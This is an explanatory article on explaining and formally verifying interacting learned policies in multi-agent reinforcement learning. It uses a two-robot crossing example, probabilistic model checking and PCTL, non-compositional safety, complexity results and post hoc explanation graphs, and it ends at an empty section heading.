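# Explaining and verifying interacting policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

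## What are interacting learned policies, and what does it take to explain or verify one?

Reinforcement learning trains software by reward. An agent (such as a robot or a program that plays one side of a game) takes an action, its environment changes, and the agent receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in an environment where each agent's actions affect what the others experience. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) lists autonomous vehicles, multi-robot control, traffic control and multiplayer games among the applications of MARL.

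Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action. The rule is usually a neural network, a large set of fitted numbers that nobody can read like a program. People who want to use a policy may want to know what it will do and why, and they may also want proof that it will never do some particular thing. Researchers have tools for both purposes when one policy acts alone, but when several learned policies act together, each one's behaviour only partly determines the outcome.

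### Two robots at a crossing

Two robots, one coming from the north and one from the east, reach a crossing with room for one robot. At each time step, each robot can Go or Wait. They choose simultaneously, so neither can see the other's choice first. Only one of the four possible combinations, Go and Go, puts both robots in the same space, so the requirement on the two robots is "never both Go".

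That requirement is a safety property, a precise statement that something bad never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. It does not require anything useful to happen, so two robots that always Wait satisfy it. Engineers who also want progress can write a reach-avoid specification, which requires a system to eventually reach one region and always stay out of another (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

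### The standard model of a team

The usual mathematical model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it part by part. For the crossing the parts might look like this:

- a set of agents: the north robot and the east robot;
- a set of states: the true positions of both robots, with a probability for each starting position;
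- a set of actions for each agent: Go and Wait, which makes four joint actions;
- a transition function: the probability that a joint action in one state leads to another (wheels slip, so a robot that chooses Go may stay where it was);
- one reward function for the whole team: a point for each robot that gets across, and a large deduction for a collision;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each: what a robot's camera shows, given that fog may hide the other robot;
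- a horizon, meaning the number of steps, or else a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The shared reward makes the problem cooperative and the separate observations make it decentralised. Since one camera image can mislead, an agent usually does better if it keeps a history of its past observations and actions. Its local policy π<sub>i</sub> maps that history h<sub>i</sub> to an action, or to a probability for each action. The joint policy is all the local policies taken together, and it determines how the whole system behaves. When the policies are random, the probability of a joint action is a product:

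π(a | h) = π<sub>1</sub>(a<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>1</sub>) × … × π<sub>n</sub>(a<sub>n</sub> | h<sub>n</sub>)

The product means that, given the histories, each agent draws its action independently. If each robot Goes with probability 0.1, both Go with probability 0.01. Any coordination between them must come from what they have observed or from the training that shaped both networks.

Finding the best joint policy is very hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that, over a finite horizon, the problem is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Under Amato's rough method of counting policies, a robot with two actions, two possible observations and five steps has about four billion policies, so two such robots have about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of policies.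 In practice, people train a team that does well instead of computing the best one. A high reward score doesn't prove that the team is safe, which is why so much work goes into checking policies after training.

Huh and Mohapatra distinguish between cooperative settings, where the agents' goals align, adversarial (or competitive) settings, where one agent's success can impede another's, and mixed settings, where interests may align at one moment and conflict at the next. The type of setting depends largely on the reward. If both robots earn points for the total number of crossings, they cooperate. If each earns points only for its own punctuality, the setting is mixed, because both lose from a crash but each would rather the other waited. If the east robot earns a point for every tick it delays the north robot, they are opponents. The Dec-POMDP covers only the cooperative case. The more general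 model, with a separate reward for each agent, is called a stochastic game.

The most common way to train a cooperative team is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training typically happens in a simulator, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, where the algorithm may use information that no agent will have later, such as the true state or the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone. One widespread design uses a centralised critic, a network that estimates how well the whole team will do. The critic's estimates guide the updates to every agent's policy during training and are not used when the team runs. Alternatively, agents can pool all their information while they run, which effectively makes them a single agent with an enormous set of actions, or they can learn separately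 from the start.

Centralised training can make a policy harder to explain. The north robot may Wait in some situation because training fitted its policy to the east robot's habits, which may not appear in what the north robot observes at run time.

### Explaining is one job, verifying another

Explaining a policy means giving a person something that helps them predict what it will do or diagnose why it acted as it did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: the whole policy, one particular sequence of events, or a single action in a given situation. Some researchers train policies that are readable from the outset, in the form of rules, a decision tree or an equation. Others explain an already trained policy without changing it, which is called post hoc explanation. One post hoc method trains a readable surrogate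 to imitate the policy network. Decision trees are the most common surrogate, used in 17 of the 34 surrogate methods that Saulières counts.

Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive computation, that a model of the system satisfies a property. It doesn't require anyone to understand the policy. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) checked a policy for a simplified version of Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and computed that the chicken reaches the other side with probability 0.7. This result is precise for the model, but it doesn't explain what goes wrong when the chicken fails to cross.

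An explanation can also leave the safety question open. Suppose the north robot follows a simple rule of waiting if the camera shows a robot in the other lane and going otherwise. Anyone can predict its choice from the camera image, but whether it ever enters the crossing at the wrong moment depends on how often fog hides the other robot, and the rule doesn't account for fog. A post hoc explanation may not even match the policy in every situation. If a decision tree chooses the same action as the network in 99% of tested situations, the remaining 1% may well include the one that ends in a crash.

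Ordinary testing proves less than verification does. Manganaris and colleagues use the term falsification for a deliberate search for a run that breaks the specification. Such a search needs fewer assumptions than a proof and works better on realistic systems. Any failure it finds is real, but a policy that passes may still be unsafe, because the search may have missed the runs that fail.

### Checking one decision at a time

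*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) starts with the simplest version of the problem of proving a property of a neural network, which it calls step-wise verification. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, the task is to determine whether any input x in X produces an output f(x) in Y. In the survey's example, a robot with a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, has an obstacle directly ahead and must choose between going forward, left or right. X contains the expected sensor reading and every reading that differs from it by no more than a fixed error on each input. The property fails if any of those readings makes the network choose "forward".

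One family of verifiers turns the network and the unsafe outcome into a set of logical constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, which is useful for debugging. The search is NP-hard, however, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The other family propagates bounds through the network, layer by layer, to get a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from inputs in X. If that region lies entirely outside Y, the property holds. If it lies entirely inside Y, the policy violates the property. Often the region is only partly inside Y because the bounds are loose, so the verifier splits X into smaller pieces and tries again. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report, methods of this kind consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties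 grew. Probabilistic variants relax the requirement that the policy never picks an unsafe action within X, and instead bound the chance that it does.

Some tools compute the whole set of inputs that lead to an unsafe action, rather than just a yes or no answer. This kind of verification comes closest to explanation, since an engineer can use the set to diagnose the policy or decide where it needs more training. Exact computation is slow here too. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one called RF-ProVe recovered about 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

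Step-wise checks need no model of the environment, which makes them comparatively fast but unable to detect failures that take several steps to develop. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state because small errors compound over a long run.

### Checking the whole run

Multi-step verification covers the closed loop in which the policy acts, the environment responds, and the policy acts again on the new situation. It checks whether any run from a given set of starting states can reach an unsafe state. This requires a model of the environment's dynamics, and the guarantee holds only for that model. If the real crossing is more slippery than the modelled one, the proof does not cover it. The field also lacks standard benchmarks for multi-step methods, which makes their progress hard to compare.

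Reachability analysis is one way to answer the question. The forward version starts with a set of possible starting states and repeatedly computes every action the policy could take and every state those actions could lead to. If none of the resulting sets touches the unsafe set, every run from those starting states is safe for the number of steps computed. The backward version starts with the unsafe set and works out which earlier states could lead into it, which shows from which states safety is guaranteed. For robots in continuous space, these sets have complicated shapes, so the tools enclose them in simpler, slightly larger ones, such as boxes. The proof remains valid because the larger sets contain every state in the exact ones. But the excess grows with each step, and Manganaris and colleagues describe how these errors compounded rapidly in early tools. If an enlarged set touches the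 unsafe set, the analysis can't establish whether the policy is safe.

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a run of a system with random behavior satisfies a property, taking into account all reachable states of a finite model. The model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probabilities of the next states for every state and action. The policy gives the probability of each action. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the actions produces a Markov chain, in which every transition between states has a known probability and no choices remain. In a small example from Gross and Spieker, the policy chooses Up with probability 0.3, and Up leads from position A to position B with probability 0.2, so this route contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B. Their program starts in the initial state, queries the policy network for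 its action probabilities, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. Storm, an existing model checker, then computes the probability that the property holds. The method only queries the network, so it works with networks of any size, but it is limited by the number of reachable states.

People write the properties in a formal language such as PCTL, short for Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic. A formula for the crossing is

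P<sub>≤0.01</sub> [ F both_go ]

In words, the formula means "the probability that both robots ever Go at the same time is at most one in a hundred". P stands for probability, and F (for "finally") means "now or at some later point". According to PRISM's *The P operator*, a page in the manual of another well-known model checker, such a formula is true in a state if the runs from that state satisfy the part in brackets with a probability that meets the bound. The formula can also include a time limit, as in an example in PRISM's *Property specification* about errors within the first 100 time units. "Both Go" is a pair of actions, but the labels in these formulas belong to states. PRISM's manual recommends adding a small module to the model that changes state when the action occurs, so the crossing needs a flag that switches on when both robots Go.

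The probability that both robots Go can be much higher over a whole run than at a single step. Suppose that while both robots are waiting, each Goes with probability 0.1 at every tick, and that once one has gone alone, the other waits until the crossing is clear and the encounter is over. On any tick that starts with both waiting, both Go with probability 0.01, which is within the bound. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, both Wait and are in the same situation at the next tick. If p is the probability that they ever both Go, then p = 0.01 + 0.81p, so p = 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.053. This exceeds the bound, so the formula is false. The risk is 1% per tick but 5.3% per encounter, so anyone who quotes a safety figure has to state which of the two it is.

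A verification result also depends on how the policy chooses its actions. Gross and Spieker trained a policy for a simplified Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, and computed the probability of a collision. The probability is 0.0 if the player always takes the action that the policy rates most likely, but 1.0 if the player draws actions at random with the policy's own probabilities. The 1.0 does not necessarily mean that the random player collides often, because the formula sets no time limit and even a small risk becomes a certainty if it keeps recurring. Still, a safety certificate for the first player would not hold for the second. The random version also took more computation to check, with 40,960 states and 1,313 seconds against 8,192 states and 146 seconds.

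Continuous environments have infinitely many states, so a verifier cannot check them one by one. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore group the states into finitely many regions and compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. They use it to check whether this probability stays below a chosen threshold from every possible starting state. The true probability may be far below the bound. For a policy that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, rectangular regions gave a bound of 0.63 and octagonal ones gave 0.0, which shows that the policy was safe and that the higher bound came from the coarseness of the rectangles. The experiments were modest in scale, with networks of two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The time horizons in the three tasks were 20, 7 and 6 steps, typically the longest that Bacci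 and Parker could check within three hours.

These two methods also rest on assumptions that a decentralised team tends to break. Gross and Spieker require a policy without memory, and Bacci and Parker do not address partial observability. Each member of a team sees only part of the state, and Marzari and colleagues observe that teams need recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, to coordinate. Model checking can in principle be extended to partial observability and to stochastic games among several agents, as *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes. For trained neural policies, though, Marzari and colleagues list multi-agent verification as an open challenge, and they leave unanswered when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

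## Why do results about each agent not add up to a result about the group?

An engineer with a verifier for single policies can check two trained robots, north and east, separately. For some properties, these checks are enough to show that the pair is safe, but they are not enough for "never both Go". A faster computer would remove only one of the obstacles.

### The number of joint states

One robot on a 20 by 20 grid has 400 possible positions, but a verifier for the whole team has to cover every combination of positions. N robots have 400<sup>N</sup> combinations, which is 160,000 for two robots, 64 million for three and about 10<sup>13</sup> for five. Gross and Spieker's check of the random Crazy Climber player covered about 31 states per second. At that speed, a model checker would need nearly an hour and a half for two robots and about 10,000 years for five.

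If each robot has a memory with ten possible values as well as a position, the number of joint states for five robots grows by another factor of 100,000. The actions multiply too, since five robots with five moves each have 3,125 joint actions in every state. Marzari and colleagues list this exponential growth among the reasons teams are hard to verify. It also affects methods for continuous space, where one optimisation problem containing all the agents soon becomes intractable. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) therefore check the agents in pairs in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*.

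The crossing has only four joint actions, so its size is no obstacle, but checking each robot separately still doesn't show whether the two are safe together.

### Properties of the whole team

Suppose an engineer tries to replace "never both Go" with one rule for each robot. Each rule fixes which actions its robot may take, so together the rules permit every pairing of an allowed action for the north robot with an allowed action for the east robot. If both rules allow Go, both robots may Go at once. The rules can therefore guarantee safety only if one of them never lets its robot Go, and that robot never gets across.

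The rules can be more useful if they depend on what each robot observes. With a traffic light, "Go only on green" is enough for each robot, provided that the light never shows green to both at once. We can't verify that condition by checking either robot, because it is a fact about the crossing.

With cameras, the same gap appears in the probabilities. Suppose two robots both follow the camera rule (Wait if another robot is visible, otherwise Go), and fog hides each robot from the other's camera 10% of the time. Checked separately, each robot wrongly Goes with probability 0.1 when the other is there. If the cameras fail independently, both robots Go with probability 0.01. If the same fog bank always blinds both cameras, that probability is 0.1, and if fog never blinds both at once, it is 0. The exact result for each robot is the same in all three cases. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*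 (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines the observation probabilities for all agents jointly, partly because correlated sensor noise is common.

*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates safety properties that depend on only one robot's state from those that depend on the joint state. Avoiding obstacles and keeping within a speed limit are local properties, while keeping a minimum distance between robots and keeping their communication network connected are global. Connectivity can't be checked one pair of robots at a time. If three robots stand in a line, the two at the ends may be out of range of each other but still exchange messages through the one in the middle, so whether a missing link matters depends on the other links. The network is connected exactly when the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix built from which robots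 are in range of which, is positive. That eigenvalue depends on the positions of all the robots.

Checking a property of one agent can require analyzing the agents together. "The north robot never hits the wall" mentions only one robot, but if the east robot can push or crowd it, whether the statement is true depends on both robots. Garg and colleagues include a term for the influence of the other robots in each robot's equation of motion.

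Outside MARL, two papers on AI agents prove that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) concerns agents that call programs, some of them dangerous. A policy counts as safe in isolation if, running alone, it never requests a dangerous program on any input. The proof constructs two numbered families of agents and pairs one agent from each. A pair is unsafe exactly when the numbers match, even though both agents in a matching pair are safe in isolation. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using three capabilities, where the first two together unlock a forbidden third. One agent has the first capability and the other has the second, so neither can reach the third alone, but together they can.

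These proofs show that a group can be unsafe even when each agent in it is safe. They don't measure how often real groups fail, and neither is about policies trained by MARL. But the crossing has the same structure, because a collision also requires two agents.

Sensible individual decisions also don't guarantee good team performance. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and it loses points if they split up. If each rescuer follows its own signal, they split up 32% of the time. With a penalty of 2 for splitting up, this policy scores 5.36 on average, close to the 6.0 that a planner who saw both signals could get. With a penalty of 20, it scores −0.4, and the rescuers do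 best by ignoring their signals and always entering the same agreed door, which scores 0 on average. Someone who examined only one rescuer would see it ignore a signal that is usually right, and might wrongly report a fault.

### Memory, and the histories that can occur

A single robot with an unreliable sensor can summarise its past in a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms contains an object and is right 85% of the time. If the robot starts at even odds, one reading of "left" raises the probability that the object is in the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The robot can then discard the readings and keep only that number, because nothing else in its past would improve its predictions.

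An agent with a partner needs more than a belief about the world. Even if the north robot knows exactly where both robots are, it may be unable to predict the east robot's next action, because that action may depend on what the east camera showed several ticks ago. The north robot therefore also needs a belief about the east robot's history. The east robot has the same problem, so each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, no finite summary is sufficient.

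Trained policies keep a cruder record of their past. A recurrent network compresses its history into a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses with the current observation to choose an action. A verifier must therefore consider possible hidden states as well as possible observations. A hidden state can occur only if it results from a history the system can produce. Marzari and colleagues call such states feasible, and they define the verification problem for a recurrent policy as a search for a feasible hidden state from which the network chooses an unsafe action.

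It is hard to tell which hidden states are feasible, meaning that some real history produces them. Standard methods enclose the feasible states in a larger, simpler set, which usually contains infeasible ones too. If the network acts unsafely only in the infeasible states, the verifier reports a counterexample that can't happen. Even with a perfect test for feasibility, computing all the unsafe hidden states exactly would remain intractable.

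In a team, the feasible histories also depend on the partners. Suppose the north robot has learned to Go whenever the east robot has stood still for three ticks, even if the east robot is just starting to move. If the east robot never waits for more than two ticks, no run contains that history and the flaw does no harm. A verifier that examines only the north robot can't rule out that history, so it raises a false alarm. If the east robot sometimes waited three ticks before moving, the same alarm would be correct.

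### Freezing the other agents

One construction does make single-agent tools usable. If every other agent's policy stays fixed, the remaining agent can treat those agents as part of its environment. When policies depend only on the current state, the new environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. For the north robot, its transition probabilities are

T<sub>N</sub>(s′ | s, a<sub>N</sub>) = Σ<sub>a<sub>E</sub></sub> π<sub>E</sub>(a<sub>E</sub> | s) × T(s′ | s, a<sub>N</sub>, a<sub>E</sub>)

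The sum runs over the east robot's possible actions and weights each outcome by the probability that the east robot's policy picks that action. If the east robot Goes with probability 0.1, then for the north robot, choosing Go leads to "both Go" with probability 0.1 and choosing Wait never does. The east robot is no longer modeled as an agent, and its policy is now part of the dynamics. Garrido-Merchán shows that this reduction is exact.

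If the partners have memories, those memories become part of the state. Since the remaining agent can't see them, it faces a partially observable problem whose hidden part includes whatever the partners remember. You, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*, build this problem explicitly. They represent each policy as a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of memory nodes, in which the current node determines the action and the next observation determines which node follows. Their extended state contains the state of the environment, the current node of every other agent, and the remaining agent's latest observation. One step works as follows:

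1. Each frozen agent takes the action that belongs to its current node, while the remaining agent chooses freely.
2. The environment moves to a new state according to the joint action.
3. Every agent receives an observation, and each frozen agent moves to the node that this observation selects.

Finite controllers limit how much the method has to track about each partner. An earlier version stored each partner's whole observation history. With two possible observations per step, a partner has 32 possible histories after five steps and over a million after twenty, while a ten-node controller never has more than ten nodes to track. You et al. also discard every extended state that the system can't reach from its starting belief, which handles feasibility exactly for these partners and this model.

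A planning algorithm can improve one agent's policy while keeping the others fixed, then move on to the next agent, until no agent improves. Fixing policies also helps with verification. Once every agent's policy is fixed, the result is a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the probability of a collision.

That probability depends on which robots are paired. In the earlier calculation, each robot chose Go with probability 0.1 per tick while waiting, and the risk that both would go on the same tick was about 5.3% per encounter. If the east robot is replaced with one that chooses Go with probability 0.5, the new risk p satisfies p = 0.05 + 0.45p, so p is about 9.1%. The north robot's old certificate no longer applies, even though its policy hasn't changed. An explanation such as "it is safe for this robot to Go here because the other one usually waits" no longer applies either.

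An engineer can avoid this dependence by assuming the worst possible partner. The north robot's worst partner is an east robot that always Goes at the first tick, which makes the risk 10%. This bound holds for every partner, including ones nobody has trained yet. But it is almost twice the true risk for the original pair, and an engineer who makes such pessimistic assumptions will reject many safe teams.

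### While the partners are still learning

The reduction requires the other policies to stay fixed, and during training they don't. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the consequences with a game in which two agents choose among three actions and share this payoff:

| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
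| **Agent plays 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Early in training, the partner is still exploring and picks each action a third of the time. Against that partner, action 0 earns an average reward of (10 − 20 + 0) / 3, or about −3.33, action 1 earns −4.67 and action 2 earns 1.33. Action 2 is the best reply, although action 0 would earn 10 if the partner always played action 0. Two agents that learn separately from such estimates both end up playing action 2 and receive 4 instead of 10.

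They also stay there, since either agent would get 0 by changing its action alone. Checking each agent with its partner's policy held fixed would correctly show that neither can do better by itself, even though the team gets less than half of the reward it could.

The usual guarantees for learning algorithms also fail when an agent's partners keep changing their policies. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, provably converges in a fixed environment under suitable conditions. When the partners' policies change, the values it is estimating change too. Many algorithms also reuse stored experience, which then comes from a joint policy the agents no longer follow. A centralised critic that takes every agent's action into account removes part of the problem, but the joint policy it evaluates is still changing.

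A proof about one saved version of the north robot therefore holds only with the saved version of the east robot used in the proof. Once training ends and the networks stay fixed, the reduction applies exactly. If the robots keep learning while in use, any update to either can invalidate the proof.

### Can the agents be checked separately after all?

In their survey of July 2026, Marzari and colleagues propose a formal definition of the verification problem for cooperative teams, which they number Definition 6. Each agent i has a recurrent policy network f<sub>i</sub>, a current observation o<sub>i</sub> and a set H<sub>i</sub>* of feasible hidden states. Y is the set of outputs that violate the team's property. The team violates the property exactly when

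f<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>, o<sub>i</sub>) ∈ Y for at least one agent i and at least one h<sub>i</sub> in H<sub>i</sub>*

So the team passes if and only if every agent passes. Marzari and colleagues add that when agents act on their own observations, engineers can verify each one independently and in parallel "without added conservatism", because the worst agent determines the team's safety.

For a speed limit this is correct, because the team breaks the limit exactly when some robot does. It doesn't work for the crossing, where Y has to be a set of actions for a single robot. If Y includes Go, the definition counts a violation whenever either robot can Go, so a team that takes turns perfectly fails the check. If Y doesn't include Go, two robots that Go together at every tick pass. A compromise would be to count Go as unsafe only when the camera shows a robot in the other lane, but then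 both camera-guided robots pass even though they can still collide in fog.

The north robot's feasible hidden states also depend on what the east robot does, as the example of the patient east robot showed. An engineer therefore has to analyse the two robots together to find H<sub>N</sub>* exactly. Checking them separately requires a larger set that allows for any behaviour by the partner, and the resulting false alarms are a form of conservatism.

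The claim therefore holds if someone has found local conditions that together imply the team's property and has a usable description of each agent's feasible histories. Marzari and colleagues leave open when checking each agent separately guarantees the team's safety, and how verification should treat coordination implicit in the agents' hidden states.

### Finding policies is harder than checking them

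Two theoretical results are about finding policies, not verifying them, though they can make verifying teams look hopeless. The first comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, which proves that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states. This holds for any fixed number of agents, two or more. For a single agent under the same limit on T, the problem is P-complete if the agent sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of it. NEXP-completeness means that a general algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

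The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for a team of two agents. The environment shows each agent a position on a large grid, but neither sees the other's position. Each names a tile, and the team loses a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same valid tiling. The team can be certain of losing nothing only if both agents' policies encode the same complete solution to the puzzle, and finding that solution is the hard part. Evaluating a given joint policy is a separate step in the proof.

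Special structure can make the search much easier, for example when one agent's actions don't affect another's transitions or observations. Robots that can collide don't have that independence. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of structured problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for two useful classes in which agents have goals to reach.

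The other result concerns alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, a language for statements such as "these two robots have a strategy that keeps the crossing safe whatever the others do". *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can decide every such statement when agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. The proof builds games that simulate arbitrary computer programs, so such an algorithm could also determine whether any program runs forever, which is impossible. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that the problem becomes decidable in restricted cases such as hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each one sees at least as much as the next. Other researchers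 have worked with agents that have no memory.

Verifying trained policies doesn't require finding a strategy. If the policies are finite-state controllers and the environment is a finite model, the system is a finite Markov chain. Each state of the chain combines the environment's state with every agent's memory node. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) assigns values to teams of controllers over these same combinations. Computing the expected reward means solving a system of linear equations, one for each combination, and a similar calculation gives the probability of a collision.

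The work grows polynomially with the number of equations, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots on the 20 by 20 grid, with ten memory nodes each, need up to 16 million equations, and five need up to about 10<sup>18</sup>. The hidden states of recurrent networks are lists of real numbers, which must first be approximated with finitely many nodes. Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of nodes can grow exponentially with the length of that list.

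## How can the behaviour of a team be explained to a person?

A model with 16 million joint states is slow to solve and too large for a person to read. Someone who supervises a team of robots usually only wants to know things like which robots do which jobs, in what order, and why they left one job undone. Boggess, Kraus and Feng introduced a method for answering such questions in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and have since extended it twice. All three versions are post hoc. They run the trained team, record what it does and discard most of the detail, without using the internals of the policy networks.

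### From recorded runs to a small graph

In their example, a drone and two ground robots search a grid that contains a victim, a fire and an obstacle. The drone needs help from a ground robot to rescue the victim, and removing the obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. The program turns the team's behaviour into a graph as follows:

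1. A user chooses features, which are yes-or-no facts about an agent. Here there are six: whether the agent detects each of the three tasks, and whether it has completed each one.
2. The program runs the team and records every joint state, the joint action taken there and the joint state that follows.
3. It replaces each agent's state with that agent's six answers, so all joint states with the same answers merge into one.
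4. It counts how often each merged state follows another and converts the counts into probabilities.

Three agents with six yes-or-no answers each allow 262,144 combinations, but the trained team reached only 63 of them, with 577 transitions. That is still too much to read, so the program finds the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. If each transition's length is minus the logarithm of its probability, the most probable path is the shortest one, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can find it.

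The program then keeps only the steps at which an agent finishes a task. In the example, the path has eight states and the chart has three columns. The drone and the second ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone fights the fire. Even the most probable path may be unlikely. If each of its seven transitions had probability 0.8, the team would follow the whole path only about 21% of the time.

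### When, why not and what

The graph can also be used to answer specific questions, such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" The program sorts the states into those where the team performs the rescue and those where it doesn't. It writes each state as a list of true and false features, then uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to find a minimal logical formula that separates the two groups. A template turns the formula into a sentence.

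To answer "Why don't the ground robots remove the obstacle here?", the program puts only the state in question in one group and the states where the robots do remove the obstacle in the other. The formula then describes a difference between the groups, for example that neither robot detects the obstacle in the state in question. The program answers "What does the drone do when it detects the victim?" without a formula, by counting the relevant actions in the matching states and reporting the most frequent one.

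Boggess and colleagues first tried adapting an earlier method for single robots directly. Its answer to the "when" question was that the drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and the first ground robot either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. This fits the recorded states but omits the help the drone needs. The improved version filters out irrelevant agents and features before computing the formula. In the user study, its answer to a similar question was that robot III rescues the victim when it and either robot I or robot II detect the victim.

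The filter relies on domain knowledge about which tasks need which partners, so some of the cooperation described in the answer was an input to the program. If the robots have learned a habit that is missing from this knowledge, such as one robot waiting because another usually goes first, the filter may remove the features that would reveal it.

Filtering also makes the computation feasible, because Quine-McCluskey's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of features. The tests covered search and rescue with up to 5 agents, food gathering with up to 9 and a warehouse with up to 19, all on a laptop. For "when" questions about four search-and-rescue robots, the unfiltered version reached the one-hour time limit, while the filtered version took 31 milliseconds. The filtered version took 3.9 seconds with 19 warehouse robots. Every summary chart took less than a second to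 generate.

### Checking a plan that the user proposes

A supervisor who sees the team's usual plan may want a different one. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) let the user specify some tasks, the order of the tasks and the robots for each. Their method then checks whether the trained team ever behaves that way.

Suppose that robots II and III usually fight the fire, I and II then remove the obstacle, and I and III finally rescue the victim. The user proposes that I and II remove the obstacle first, then I rescues the victim alone, and then II and III fight the fire. In PCTL\*, an extension of PCTL that can express such sequences, the proposal becomes

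P<sub>&gt;0</sub> [ F (obstacle_I_II ∧ F (victim_I ∧ F fire_II_III)) ]

The sign ∧ means "and", so the formula is true if the three events occur in this order with a probability above zero. The program proceeds in four steps:

1. It builds a graph from recorded runs, as before, but the states record only which tasks each robot has completed.
2. The model checker PRISM searches the graph for a path that fits the proposal.
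3. If there is none, the program runs the team again from selected states. It prefers states whose paths already fulfil more of the proposal and, among those, states with fewer samples. The experiments used 10 extra runs of at most 50 steps.
4. It adds the new transitions and checks again. If there is still no path, it generates reasons.

In the example, no path fulfils even the first part of the proposal. The program collects the states in which the robots have just removed the obstacle and compares them with the rest. In those states, robots II and III have fought the fire, and robots I and II have removed the obstacle. A robot can finish at most one task per step, so the robots must have fought the fire earlier. The first reason is therefore that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle.

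The program moves the fire to the front of the plan and checks again. Now the first two tasks succeed and the rescue fails, because whenever robot I rescues the victim, robot III does too. The second reason is therefore that robot I needs robot III's help. Adding robot III makes the plan feasible, and the program stops.

"Must" and "needs" here describe the trained policy. If the robots could remove the obstacle first but had learned to start with the fire, the recorded runs would look the same and the program would give the same reason. A user couldn't tell from the answer whether retraining would help.

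A "no" is also not proof, because the extra runs may miss something the team can do. Boggess and colleagues say that it holds with high probability if the runs are numerous and long enough. A "yes" may be wrong too, although they call it certain because every transition in the graph comes from at least one recorded step. A path can join steps from different runs. Suppose the robots complete tasks A, B, C, D, E in one run and B, A, C, E, D in another. After C, both runs are in the same abstract state, so the graph contains the path A, B, C, E, D. But the robots' real positions may differ at that point, and the policy may never produce that order. A "yes" is therefore safe to rely on only after someone has found a complete run that fits the plan.

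The experiments covered four domains. The largest team had nine agents, which hold doors open for one another by standing on pressure plates. Feasible plans took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds to check. Infeasible plans took 2.2 to 126.8 seconds, and the nine-agent case was the slowest of these.

### Teams without a shared clock

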